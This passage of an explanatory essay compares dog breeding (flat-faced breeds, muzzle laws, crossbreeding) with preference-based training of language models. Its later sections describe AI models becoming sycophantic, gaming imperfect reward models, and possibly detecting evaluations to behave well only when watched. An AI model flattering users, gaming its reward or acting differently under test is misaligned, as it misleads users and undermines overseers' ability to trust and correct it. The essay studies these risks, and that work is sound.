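Enforcement began slowly. The LINDA. article *Eerste sancties tegen fokken van honden met te korte snuit* reports that the campaign group Dier&Recht saw no action against offenders and asked inspectors to visit a Bulldog breeder, who then received a warning. Breeders who ignore the law risk heavy fines.

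Inspectors can find pedigree breeders through the kennel club, but other breeders are much harder to find. The government told the Tweede Kamer in its 2019–2020 session that hobby breeders did not have to register and that people who bred "lookalikes" without pedigrees were not organized. It therefore had no count of the people breeding extreme dogs when the criteria took effect, so nobody can tell how much breeding has since shifted to breeders who are hard to find.

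Buyers can also get a flat-faced puppy from abroad. At a meeting described in the Raad van Beheer's *Informatieavond wetgeving fokken met gezelschapsdieren* (2019), the kennel club told breeders that the inspectors' job included checking imports. But Dutch breeding rules do not apply to breeders in other countries. A ban on keeping flat-faced dogs would close this gap. The Netherlands has had such a ban for hairless and fold-eared cats since 1 January 2026. For dogs, the government told the Tweede Kamer (2026) that it was waiting for a risk assessment, while geneticists studied how the skulls of flat-faced puppies develop.

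Drimble's *Nieuwe fokregels zetten rem op kortsnuitige honden* (2026) reports that the number of newly insured flat-faced dogs has fallen by 41% since 2019. Insured imports would be counted too, so imports cannot have fully replaced Dutch puppies unless fewer owners now buy insurance. But the law may not have caused the fall, since there are signs that demand is also weakening in Britain, which has no muzzle limit. The figure also doesn't show whether the flat-faced dogs people still buy are any healthier.

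### Courts, shows and refunds

A Norwegian animal protection society sued the national kennel club, two breed clubs and six breeders under a law that requires breeding to produce robust, healthy animals. In 2023 the Supreme Court concluded that breeding Cavaliers from the current gene pool was illegal. It allowed English Bulldog breeding only under a program to reduce BOAS and similar diseases.

Treating the two breeds differently makes some genetic sense. Nearly every Cavalier in the Dutch and Danish scans had the skull malformation, so breeders have almost no unaffected dogs to breed from, while Bulldogs vary more in how well they breathe. It is too early to see whether the ruling has affected the Cavaliers' spinal disease, because puppies born since then are three years old at most and many dogs develop cavities in the spinal cord later than that.

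Germany has long banned breeding when the offspring are likely to suffer from inherited defects. In January 2022 it also barred dogs with signs of certain hereditary conditions from shows and field trials. This removes a reward for breeding extreme dogs, but only about a third of German dogs have kennel club pedigrees, and the rule doesn't affect sellers who never enter shows. As with the breathing limit at Crufts, show dogs may look healthier simply because the sick ones stay at home.

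In early 2026 the Dutch government expected the European Union to adopt a regulation soon on the welfare and traceability of dogs and cats. It would ban breeding from or exhibiting animals with certain traits, which officials still had to specify. A common rule could reduce the problem of imports, at least from other member states. Its effect on flat-faced dogs will depend on whether the list of traits includes short muzzles and how short a muzzle must be to count.

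In Australia, a buyer used consumer law instead. McGreevy and colleagues describe *Taylor v Lay* (2023), in which a New South Wales tribunal considered a Bulldog puppy with severe BOAS and a badly underdeveloped windpipe. The tribunal found a "major failure" of the guarantee that goods must be of acceptable quality. A news report quoted in the forum thread *Woman ordered to pay 6k for selling sick dog* (Luvapoo, 2023) appears to describe the same case. According to that report, the breeder had not known about the disease but had to pay A$13,194. The buyer had claimed much more, but she had turned down a refund and could not recover the later vet's bills.

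Breeders have a reason to test the parents if they have to pay even for a disease nobody had noticed. Consumer law also covers sellers outside the kennel clubs. But the results are hard to predict. New Zealand's Disputes Tribunal, in *DQ v IC* (2023), applied a similar guarantee and found that a puppy with severe hip dysplasia was of acceptable quality.

A buyer also has to recognize the disease before making a claim. In the study by Youens and colleagues, 51% of Pugs had a breathing score that indicated airway disease, but only 29% of owners said their Pug had a breathing problem. In June, the Veterinary Practitioners Board of NSW published guidance for vets that addresses this problem in *BoardTalk* (2026). As McGreevy and colleagues summarize it, vets must record diseases caused by body shape in specific terms and tell owners about them without playing them down as normal for the breed.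 If the disease was probably present at purchase, vets must also direct owners to the state's consumer agency. The board recommends the Innate Health Assessment as a guide to which dogs are fit to breed.

McGreevy and colleagues praise the guidance, but they are not outside observers, since an earlier issue, *BoardTalk* (2024), lists Paul McGreevy as a member of the board. It is too soon to know whether vets follow the guidance or breeders change their dogs in response.

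### When the law picks a measurement

A muzzle limit is easy to enforce. A vet needs only a tape measure, and an owner can't improve the result by getting the dog fit before the test. The Dutch government also points out that its criteria address harms of a short skull besides BOAS. A Pug that breathes fairly well may still have exposed eyes that are easily injured.

But within a breed, muzzle length is a poor predictor of breathing problems. The limit would exclude the many King Charles Spaniels with no detectable breathing problem, yet it could allow a Norwich Terrier with a blocked airway. Measurement error matters little for Pugs, since almost all of them are far below the 0.3 limit, but a few millimeters could decide whether an owner may breed from a dog close to it.

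Breeders could also meet the limit without improving the airway. Selecting for a slightly longer nose tip would raise the ratio but might leave the throat as crowded as before. Surgery can also make a dog look fitter to breed by relieving an obstruction that its puppies will still inherit. The explanatory note to the 2023 Dutch rule in the government gazette, Staatscourant (2023), mentions parents that have had related operations.

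Denmark's limit on breathing grades would exclude far fewer Pugs than the Dutch limit. Of the 48 Pugs in Youens's sample that had not had airway surgery, 24 were at grade 1 and none was at grade 0, so half could meet the Danish requirement of grade 0 or 1 and be bred despite their flat faces. The Dutch limit would exclude nearly all 48. The Danish approach lets the breed continue and relies on gradual improvement, while the Dutch one requires a different-looking dog, which breeders can hardly produce from Pugs alone.

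England has had a more general rule since 2018. Licensed commercial breeders may not keep a dog for breeding if its genes, body or health make it reasonable to expect harm to the dog or its puppies. Youens and colleagues argue that this could exclude any dog with breathing grade 2 or 3, which would include almost half of the Pugs they studied. Local authorities can fine offenders up to £5,000 on the spot or revoke their licenses, but inspectors will not know a dog's grade unless they have it tested.

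### Restoring a gene to the Dalmatian

Crossbreeding can restore a gene that a breed has lost. No purebred Dalmatian had a working copy of the gene SLC2A9, so breeders who wanted dogs with normal uric acid crossed Dalmatians with a Pointer.

A puppy from such a cross gets a working copy from the Pointer and a faulty one from the Dalmatian. One working copy is enough to keep uric acid normal. The breeder then mates this puppy to a purebred Dalmatian, a step called a backcross. On average, half of the new litter inherits the working copy, and the breeder picks the best-looking of those puppies for the next backcross.

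The average share of Pointer ancestry halves with each backcross, from 50% in the first cross to 25% after one backcross and about 1.6% after five. The working gene remains because the breeder has selected for it in every generation. If two of these dogs mate, on average a quarter of their puppies will have two working copies and will pass one to all their offspring.

The puppies may also inherit the Pointer's version of the neighboring gene for spot size, so breeders might have to accept less perfect spots until the two genes separate.

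The breed club resisted the project even though it offered a cure for an inherited defect. *You could get the best of both breeds or the worst of both* (Youens, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some breed clubs still refuse to recognize dogs born outside a closed register. The Finnish Kennel Club, by contrast, has approved planned crosses since 1997, beginning with Pinschers and Schnauzers, which were once a single breed. In 2023 it accepted projects for French Bulldogs and Cavaliers. British breeders have crossed the Griffon Bruxellois with the Australian Terrier to reduce the skull malformation that also affects Cavaliers.

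### Pugs crossed with Jack Russells and Beagles

A flat face is harder to correct than a single faulty gene, because the look that breeders want to keep is part of the disease. In August 2026, Youens and colleagues published a comparison of 51 Pugs with 51 Jugs (Pug and Jack Russell Terrier) and 48 Puggles (Pug and Beagle). All were British pets, with a median age of four. The same vet examined every dog and gave it the standard exercise test for breathing, and the owners answered questions about their dogs' health and behavior.

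| | Pug | Jug | Puggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average craniofacial ratio | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Breathing grade 0 | 0 of 48 | 51 of 51 | 47 of 48 |
| Eyelids that roll inward | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| Owner reports a problem with heat | 43% | 6% | 13% |
| Owner rates quality of life as excellent | 59% | 92% | 81% |
| Median vet's bills per month | £42 | £10 | £10 |
| Severely overweight | 24% | 2% | 38% |

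Owners volunteered for the study, and the vet could see which kind of dog she was grading. Nobody has validated the breathing test for crossbreeds. But none of these problems could plausibly explain the whole difference between 98 of 99 crossbreeds with normal breathing and none of the 48 Pugs. An earlier German study also found that crosses between Pugs and Parson Russell Terriers did better than Pugs on respiratory tests, though it included only seven crosses.

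Owners reported similar emotional closeness to all three kinds of dog, with median scores out of 50 of 45 for Pugs and Puggles and 47 for Jugs. The dogs did not differ significantly in aggression, excitability, fear or separation anxiety. Both crosses were easier to train than Pugs, but Puggles were less attached to their owners and sought less attention. Puggle owners were also the most likely to say that their dog behaved worse than they had expected. The study gives owners little reason to fear that a dog with a healthier face would be less affectionate, though it does not prove that the three kinds behave alike.

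### What would breeders and buyers lose?

First-generation crosses are more predictable than later ones, so the common objection that nobody can predict how crossbred puppies will turn out applies less to them. Each first-generation puppy gets half its genes from each breed, but when two such dogs mate, their puppies can inherit very different mixtures. More than half of the Jugs and Puggles were first-generation crosses, so their good results may not hold in later generations. Youens and colleagues recommend following those generations too.

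Backcrossing Jugs to Pugs could undo the benefit. If the effects of the genes for muzzle length add up, a typical Jug mated to a typical Pug would have puppies with an average ratio of about 0.27, below the Dutch limit. Dalmatian breeders could return to the old look because they needed to keep only one gene. The Pug's old look includes the short skull, so Pug breeders would have to stop backcrossing earlier and accept a different-looking dog.

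The choice of the other breed matters too. Beagles and Pugs both tend to put on weight, and more Puggles (crosses of the two) than Pugs were severely overweight. Proschowsky and colleagues warn that deliberately crossed dogs can have their own health and behavior problems. They also argue that a purebred puppy's breed helps owners predict its adult size, grooming needs and likely diseases.

Dutch law now makes such crosses difficult. The KNMvD's *Informatieblad fokken met huisdieren voor dierenarts* (2020), a guide from the Dutch veterinary association, still allowed breeding from a dog that failed the criteria in exceptional cases, as part of a program to produce healthier animals. The 2023 rule banned using such dogs even for outcrosses. This prevents breeders from using a token cross as an excuse, and it spares a Pug that struggles to breathe from pregnancy. But a Dutch breeder also cannot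 legally mate a typical Pug to a Jack Russell, a cross that produced 51 dogs with normal breathing in Britain. About four in five of the crosses would pass the 0.3 limit, but only about one in twenty would meet the Dutch ideal of a ratio above 0.5.

Many buyers will not want a cross, however healthy it is. In a survey published in January 2026, Youens and colleagues asked 4,899 people in Britain about crossbreeding. The main attractions of a flat-faced cross were better health and more genetic diversity. The main obstacles were wanting a purebred dog or a particular breed, worries about looks and temperament, and doubts about the ethics of crossbreeding. Good health was a low priority for some owners, especially those with purebred flat-faced dogs. The survey spread through social media, vets and charities, so its participants may not represent the public. Breeders can also earn more from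 Pugs than from Pug crosses. Owners in the health study had paid a median of £1,075 for a Pug, £500 for a Jug and £600 for a Puggle.

Breeders who reject crossbreeding must rely on the genetic variation within the breed. English Bulldogs may have little left, as Pedersen and colleagues argued in 2016. Selecting dogs with better breathing grades should still help somewhat, but few if any Bulldogs carry the genes for a much longer face.

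As a compromise, Denmark's kennel club opened the registers of the Pug, Bulldog and French Bulldog in May 2024 to outside dogs that have a breathing grade of 0 or 1 and pass an assessment of their appearance. A Jug would easily meet the breathing requirement, but it might not look enough like a Pug to be accepted.

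## Is training a model on preferences the same kind of process as breeding?

Breeding makes some kinds of animal more common, and preference-based training makes some kinds of answer more common. In their simplest forms, the two processes follow the same formula. But natural selection and most methods of training neural networks follow it too, so the formula alone can't show whether training language models on preferences will go wrong the way breeding Pugs did.

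### The shared formula

The breeder's equation predicts the change in a trait that breeders select. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, covers any trait z, whether or not anyone selects it:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Here w is an animal's fitness, the number of offspring it leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if animals with more of the trait leave more offspring and negative if they leave fewer. In the last term, E means the average and Δz is the difference in the trait between an animal's offspring and the animal. *Price's equation made clear* calls the covariance term selection and the last term transmission. If all offspring were exact copies of their parents, the transmission term would be zero and the covariance would account for the whole change, as *The Price Equation Program* explains.

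In preference-based training, a possible answer to a prompt corresponds to an animal, and becoming more probable corresponds to leaving many offspring. The ideal solution makes each answer's probability proportional to p₀ × exp(βr), where p₀ is its starting probability, r is its reward, and β is the strength of selection (one divided by the β used earlier). When β is zero, the starting model does not change. As β grows without limit, the model gives only the highest-reward answers among those it could already produce, according to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026).

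The exponential comes from balancing reward against distance. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r − (1/β) log(p/p₀) must be the same for every answer. Solving for p gives the formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it this way, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that no other solution is as good. Physicists call this formula the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

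Now let z be any property of an answer, such as whether it is true. Three lines give the effect of stronger selection on its average:

E_β[z] = Σ p₀ z exp(βr) / Σ p₀ exp(βr)

dE_β[z]/dβ = E_β[rz] − E_β[r] × E_β[z]

dE_β[z]/dβ = Cov_β(r, z)

The first line is the average of z under the trained model, the second differentiates it, and the third is the definition of covariance. A property therefore becomes more common whenever it correlates positively with reward, even if nobody meant to reward it.

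For the total change, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that

E_β[z] − E₀[z] = Cov₀(z, exp(βr)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(βr) under the starting model. They wanted to explain why training can make models more sycophantic, but their result is also the Price equation without its transmission term. An answer's fitness is exp(βr), and Z is the average fitness.

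### Four answers to one question

Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of four answers to a question. The answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, and only the top-scoring one is false.

| | Start (β = 0) | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer, score 2 | 25.0% | 53.4% | 77.6% |
| True answer, score 1 | 25.0% | 19.7% | 10.5% |
| Another true answer, score 1 | 25.0% | 19.7% | 10.5% |
| True answer, score 0 | 25.0% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
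| Accuracy | 75% | 47% | 22% |
| Average reward | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.76 |

The reward rises at every step while accuracy falls. The covariance between reward and truth starts at −0.25, so accuracy initially falls by 25 percentage points per unit of β. By β = 2, the rate has slowed to 18 points per unit, because most answers are already the same false one, leaving less variation to select from.

Training can also exaggerate a preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of one point means that 73% of people would pick the false answer over one of the true answers that score 1. At β = 1, the trained model favors the false answer over that true one in the same proportion, 73 to 27. At β = 2, the proportion rises to 88 to 12, even though about a quarter of people would pick the true answer.

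Developers can also select answers without changing the model. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N answers and developers keep the one with the highest score from the reward model, much as a breeder keeps the best puppy of a litter. With the four answers above, the selected answer is true 56% of the time when N is two and only 32% of the time when N is four. Shapira and colleagues show that a covariance also determines this change, where an answer's fitness depends on how it ranks among the model's other possible answers.

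A small trial of mild selection may not show the effect of strong selection. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few very high-scoring bad answers can reverse the direction of change as β grows. In another invented example, half of a model's answers are false before training. Every true answer scores 1. Of the false answers, 99 in 100 score 0, but one in 100 is so persuasive that it scores 5. Training lowers the share of false answers from 50% to 48% at β = 1, but raises it to 97% at β = 2.

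### What the result leaves out

All this assumes that training reaches the ideal solution. The usual reinforcement learning algorithms approximate it only when they run nearly to completion on a flexible enough network, so a run that stops early may produce a different mix of answers.

The ideal solution also treats every prompt separately, as if developers could change the answers to one question without affecting any others. A real model uses the same weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, for every prompt, so rewarding agreement about poetry might make it more agreeable about medicine. This side effect resembles a gene affecting two traits, and the covariance for a single prompt does not capture it.

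Breeding departs from the simple formula in a different way, because puppies are not copies of their parents. *The 'algebra of evolution'* gives the response to selection as the covariance between fitness and the additive genetic part of a trait, so links between traits that come only from how owners keep their dogs are not passed on. In the ideal form of training, no links are lost this way. If a model's true answers happen to be longer than its false ones, rewarding truth alone makes its answers longer on average.

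The Price equation can't show that training is more like breeding than like natural selection, because it fits all three. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to derive a common form for natural selection, Bayesian updating and the main algorithms for training neural networks. In a population, the change due to selection is the slope of fitness with respect to each trait, multiplied by a matrix of how the traits vary together. In plain gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, a constant replaces that matrix. Frank describes the common form as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis.

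### Breeding or natural selection?

The choice of comparison matters because different comparisons lead people to different conclusions about AI risk. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training with natural selection. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception. They argue that an AI may likewise end up wanting something other than what its developers rewarded. Their case also depends on other claims, including that some of these mismatches will stay hidden until the AI is very capable.

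The AI researcher Paul Christiano had already objected to Yudkowsky's comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called natural selection a "relatively weak analogy" because developers can shape training deliberately. He thought animal breeding was a better analogy, and that it supported a "much more tentative conclusion". He argued that humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the current range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding program carefully, he thought, it might not break down until the humans it produced were far beyond current human abilities.

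This is a thought experiment, and Christiano says he mostly states his disagreements without argument. He also does not conclude that training is safe. In the same essay, he says there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, and he doubts that anyone could build a reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximize as hard as possible.

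Some defenders of the breeding comparison are more optimistic and point to dogs. People bred dogs to live with them, and most dogs rarely attack anyone unprovoked. Defenders also note that dogs respond hormonally to human faces and have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves. They think we should judge dogs by how well they behave in the homes people bred them for, not by whether they maximize their number of descendants, which breeders never wanted. But even an optimist may hesitate to apply this reasoning to a superintelligence, because one as devoted as a dog might prefer to replace us with more perfect owners.

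Critics reply that dogs are a favorable example, since people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. They also argue that breeders start with an animal they know. Dogs vary in fairly predictable ways, and one generation can't differ much from the last. Developers know much less about what is happening inside a neural network, so selecting on its answers could change it in ways they are not checking. The critics add that breeders failed to produce a Pug that looked right and breathed well, even though they knew the animal and had a clear target.

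Defenders answer that developers can specify what they want with billions of examples, and that separately trained networks often turn out surprisingly alike. That is a reason to expect training to be predictable, but a predictable process can still have a bad target, such as the flat faces that breeders were very successful at producing.

The objection about new situations is harder to answer. A pet dog lives in much the same kind of home as its parents did. An AI system that began as a chatbot might later have options it never had in training, such as acting without human oversight. Developers cannot fully test what it would do with real power, because giving it that power would be dangerous and it might recognize a staged version as a test. In reply to a related worry, Christiano says developers need not make a single large jump from weak systems to strong ones, since they can continue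 training as capability gradually increases. That would make each step smaller, but the last step would still lead to a situation nobody had tested.

### How reassuring are dogs?

Breeding gave people friendly dogs, and it also gave them dogs that struggle to breathe. A reassuring account of dogs has to include both.

Dogs' friendliness and the harm from breeding may come mainly from different periods. *Dog domestication, from the fierce to the feisty* (Fillios, 2025) describes the prevailing view that intensive breeding in the Victorian era selected for traits such as shortened snouts. Dogs had lived with people for thousands of years by then, so much of their friendliness was probably far older. If so, defenders could argue that dog shows and fashion caused the harm, and that selecting for good behavior worked well.

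The health record partly supports this defense. Crosses between Pugs and Jack Russells breathed normally and were about as close to their owners as Pugs were. So friendliness did not have to come with breathing problems.

But both results came from people choosing the dogs they preferred. An owner notices at once if a dog bites and has a strong reason not to breed from it, but may hear a Pug snore every night and think it normal. The results differed because of what people noticed and cared about, and would have differed even if people had selected for temperament and appearance at the same time. Dogs are therefore good evidence that selection can produce friendly behavior when people can easily recognize it, but much weaker evidence about qualities that people overlook or misjudge.

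A defender could also reply that a sick Pug is not misaligned, since it doesn't wish to harm anyone and its illness isn't disloyalty. That is fair about the dog's motives, but most owners presumably want a healthy dog, and many didn't get one. The Pug's breathing problems show that selection can produce a result far from what people want, even when the animal means well.

### What developers can do that breeders can't

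A breeder can choose only among animals that exist, and doesn't need to know how their genes produce a short muzzle or a calm temperament. In training, gradient descent estimates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the reward, then adjusts all the weights together. Reinforcement learning still involves selection among the model's answers, though some people doubt that training counts as selection, because there is only one model and no population of competing models. The model writes varied answers, and the reward determines which ones the gradient updates make more probable.

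This makes training much faster than breeding. Even strict selection would need many generations to improve a flat-faced breed's breathing by one full grade. Developers can correct a fault far sooner if the reward reflects it, but an error in the reward also shows up sooner in the model's answers.

Developers can also restore an earlier model exactly by loading a saved copy of its weights, whereas Dalmatian breeders had to cross their dogs with a Pointer to recover a gene the breed had lost. But someone has to notice the fault first, and a company that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

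The penalty for moving away from the starting model is another safeguard. In the show ring, the meaning of "short" changes as the breed does, but with a fixed reward, starting model and β, the ideal solution is a definite stopping point. This safeguard weakens if developers train again and measure the distance from the newly trained model. Two rounds at β = 1 multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r) twice, which is the same as one round at β = 2. In the first example, accuracy would fall to 47% after the first round and 22% after the second, although each round would look equally cautious. A smaller β slows this drift, but *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that it can't guarantee the right direction without information related to the harm.

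### A model can know what its judges want

A dog's genes contain no description of a good companion, but a language model can represent concepts such as honesty and explain why flattery can hurt someone. Developers can therefore write down principles and train the model to apply them, which gives them a way to influence its behavior in cases no rater has seen.

But a model that understands what people want doesn't necessarily act on it. It can also represent what a rater will approve of, and acting on either may produce the same answer in training. Christiano accepts that, at some level of capability, systems with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training because doing so helps them keep their influence. Good performance would then be little evidence of which motive a system had.

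A sufficiently capable model could also detect an evaluation, behave well during it and behave differently elsewhere. Owners can influence a breathing test by choosing which dogs to bring and treating them beforehand, but a Pug doesn't know that a vet is grading its breathing and can't hold back its snoring. Christiano thinks researchers can study this kind of deception in models before it becomes dangerous, and agrees that failing to solve it could leave other problems unnoticed. Dog breeders haven't had to deal with deception by the animal being tested, so their record may make testing look easier than it will be for AI.

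### Who bears the harm?

When breeding goes wrong, the animal suffers most. The owner may pay large vet bills and grieve when the dog dies early, but they still got the affectionate, flat-faced companion they wanted. Harm from language models falls mainly on users and other people.

This could make faults in models easier to correct, because users, unlike dogs, can complain. A user who finds that a program the model wrote doesn't work has a clear reason to give the answer a low rating. But someone who receives pleasant but false medical advice may rate it highly and never discover the mistake. If they pass the advice on to a relative, the relative may be harmed without having had a chance to rate the answer.

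## Which of the breeding failures appear in language models?

A chatbot may flatter its users because raters rewarded flattery, but it may also have learned the habit earlier, from human writing. Finding a fault in a finished model therefore doesn't show that preference-based training caused it. Dairy researchers had the same difficulty working out whether selection for milk had lowered fertility, and the Minnesota herd helped because it included cows that nobody had selected for milk. For language models, the best evidence comes from comparing a model before and after training on preferences, or from changing only the strength of selection and comparing the answers.

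### Longer answers, more lists and favorite words

A reward model should predict what people prefer, but it can favor features they dislike. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. For each of these five features, they took 100 questions and collected three human judgments on each pair of answers. They compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

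The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. For jargon and vagueness, they did worse than chance. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

Lists were different because people favored them too. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people did so at a roughly similar rate. In the data used to train these reward models, when only one of two answers had list formatting, raters had picked it 65.5% of the time. So if chatbots use too many lists, the reward models are still reflecting a preference the raters had. People comparing two answers side by side tend to pick the one with a list, whether or not they would want a list in every answer.

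These tests covered reward models, not the language models that developers train with them. The covariance result predicts that training will move a language model toward whatever its reward model scores highly, but not how far the model will move in a real training run.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The base version had only learned to predict text. The other had also gone through fine-tuning and preference training, and it used "nuanced" about 84 times as often and "underscore" about 29 times as often. It used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and 813 of them were also more common in its output than in the real second halves.

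Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like such words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. They showed them pairs of abstracts in which one version contained more of the words than the other. In the 4,039 choices that remained after the researchers removed careless participants, people preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

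The researchers call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats every choice as independent, even though each person made up to 20. Their regression, which allows for differences between people, gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a lead of 2.4 points over an even split could be chance. Even if the preference is real, it is too small to explain the largest changes. Under the ideal formula, a selection strength of 10 (a β of 0.1 in the training objective) would multiply the odds of the preferred kind of text by about 2.6. When the version with more of the words contained "nuanced", people chose it 46.6% of the time.

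Preference training may well have helped spread these words, but the experiment doesn't establish that, and the two versions of Llama also differed in other training. The evidence that reward models exaggerate some features is stronger. Here the parallel with breeding is fairly close, since a judge who always favors the shorter of two muzzles and a reward model that always favors the longer of two answers both set no limit on the trait they favor. The harm from language models is usually much smaller, though, because an answer that is too long mostly wastes the reader's time.

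### When stronger selection makes answers worse

Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy so far that what it stands for gets worse. Leo Gao and colleagues measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead, both to provide the comparisons for training smaller reward models and to give the "true" score of the answers selected using those smaller models.

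In best-of-N sampling, where developers keep the highest-scoring of N answers, the gain in true score followed the curve

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the training penalty). The slope of the gain is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). It falls back to zero at twice that distance, and beyond that the selected answers are worse than unselected ones.

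For best-of-N sampling, the divergence is about log N − (N − 1)/N, so it grows very slowly with N. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives these gains:

| Answers to choose from (N) | Distance (d) | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.00 |

In this example, choosing from six answers gives three quarters of the possible benefit, and only a very large search does harm. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further than best-of-N sampling usually does. The curve for reinforcement learning is d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

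The problem also appears in methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so longer answers can't be the whole explanation.

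*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined how much extra data helps by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It found that the highest true gain fits a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but the square-root term by only 1.4. The highest gain keeps rising, but each further improvement needs far more data. The study also found that true scores can depart from a bell curve, especially at the extremes, where the answers chosen by strong selection lie.

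These experiments do show causation, because the researchers varied the strength of selection and watched the true score rise and fall. The weakness is that they measured quality with another model instead of people. The pattern resembles the one in flat-faced dogs, where moderate shortening of the muzzle did little harm and further shortening did a lot, but the causes differ. A short muzzle harms the dog even if the judge measures it perfectly, whereas overoptimization in these experiments comes from errors in the reward model, which better data can reduce.

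The same problem is visible in image generators. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, tuned a generator to score well with a program that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. They also tried other rewards, including one in which an AI model checked whether a picture showed the right number of animals. The generator learned to draw something resembling the written number instead of the right number of animals, which is rather like dyeing a show dog's coat. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, reported that too much tuning on an aesthetic score can make a generator's pictures look alike. The reward caused this change too, and the parallel with dog shows is close because the score measures only appearance.

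### Agreement instead of accuracy

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined the comparisons that developers use for training. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities. This showed that the data could encourage sycophancy, but not that training on it made models more sycophantic.

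Shapira and colleagues tested that step by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones.

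They then used best-of-N sampling on an ordinary model. Increasing N made the selected answer more likely to endorse the user's mistake on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less likely to on the others. Since only the strength of selection changed, this is good evidence that selecting for reward can both cause and reduce sycophancy. In a separate comparison over all the questions, a model was more sycophantic after full preference training than before it.

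Selection also requires variation. A model that agrees with the user's mistake once in a hundred answers has about 4% as much variance as one that agrees half the time, so the same difference in reward changes its behavior much less. A model that is sure of a fact is therefore harder to train to agree with a user who gets it wrong, much as a breed with no long-muzzled dogs is hard to breed toward a longer face.

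Sycophancy remains common on some subjects. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in May 2026, found it in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. It described these two subjects as exceptions. Users have few ways to find out that advice on either subject was bad. These figures describe finished models, so they can't show how much of the sycophancy comes from preference training.

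Having AI models compare the answers instead of people wouldn't necessarily help. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three commercial models to choose between a flattering answer and a neutral one. The models chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

A model trained on preferences can be less accurate even if the judge is always truthful. Suppose an object lands on the left of a table half the time and on the right the other half. A judge sees where it landed and says which of two predictions was closer. "Middle" loses to "left" when the object lands on the left, but wins when it lands on the right. Every prediction therefore beats every other half the time, and the Bradley-Terry model gives all three a probability of one third, even though the object never lands in the middle.

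Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, found this effect in a small language model that predicted what would happen when a simulated robot pushed a cube. The model started out accurate, but training on a truthful judge's comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulation. Training on the same comparisons with a method that accounted for how the judge chose caused almost no such shift. The experiment tested one narrow task, not a chatbot, but it shows that the way developers turn comparisons into scores can do damage even when the judge is truthful.

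Sycophancy is more like the French Bulldog's narrow nostrils than the reduced fertility of high-yielding cows. Milk and fertility partly compete, because a high-yielding cow may have less energy left for reproduction. But breeders could have widened the bulldog's nostrils without giving up the breed's look. Similarly, agreement and accuracy compete only when the user is wrong, and even then the reward models scored corrections higher on most questions.

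### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a model that pleased its evaluators too much is an update to GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI published an account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

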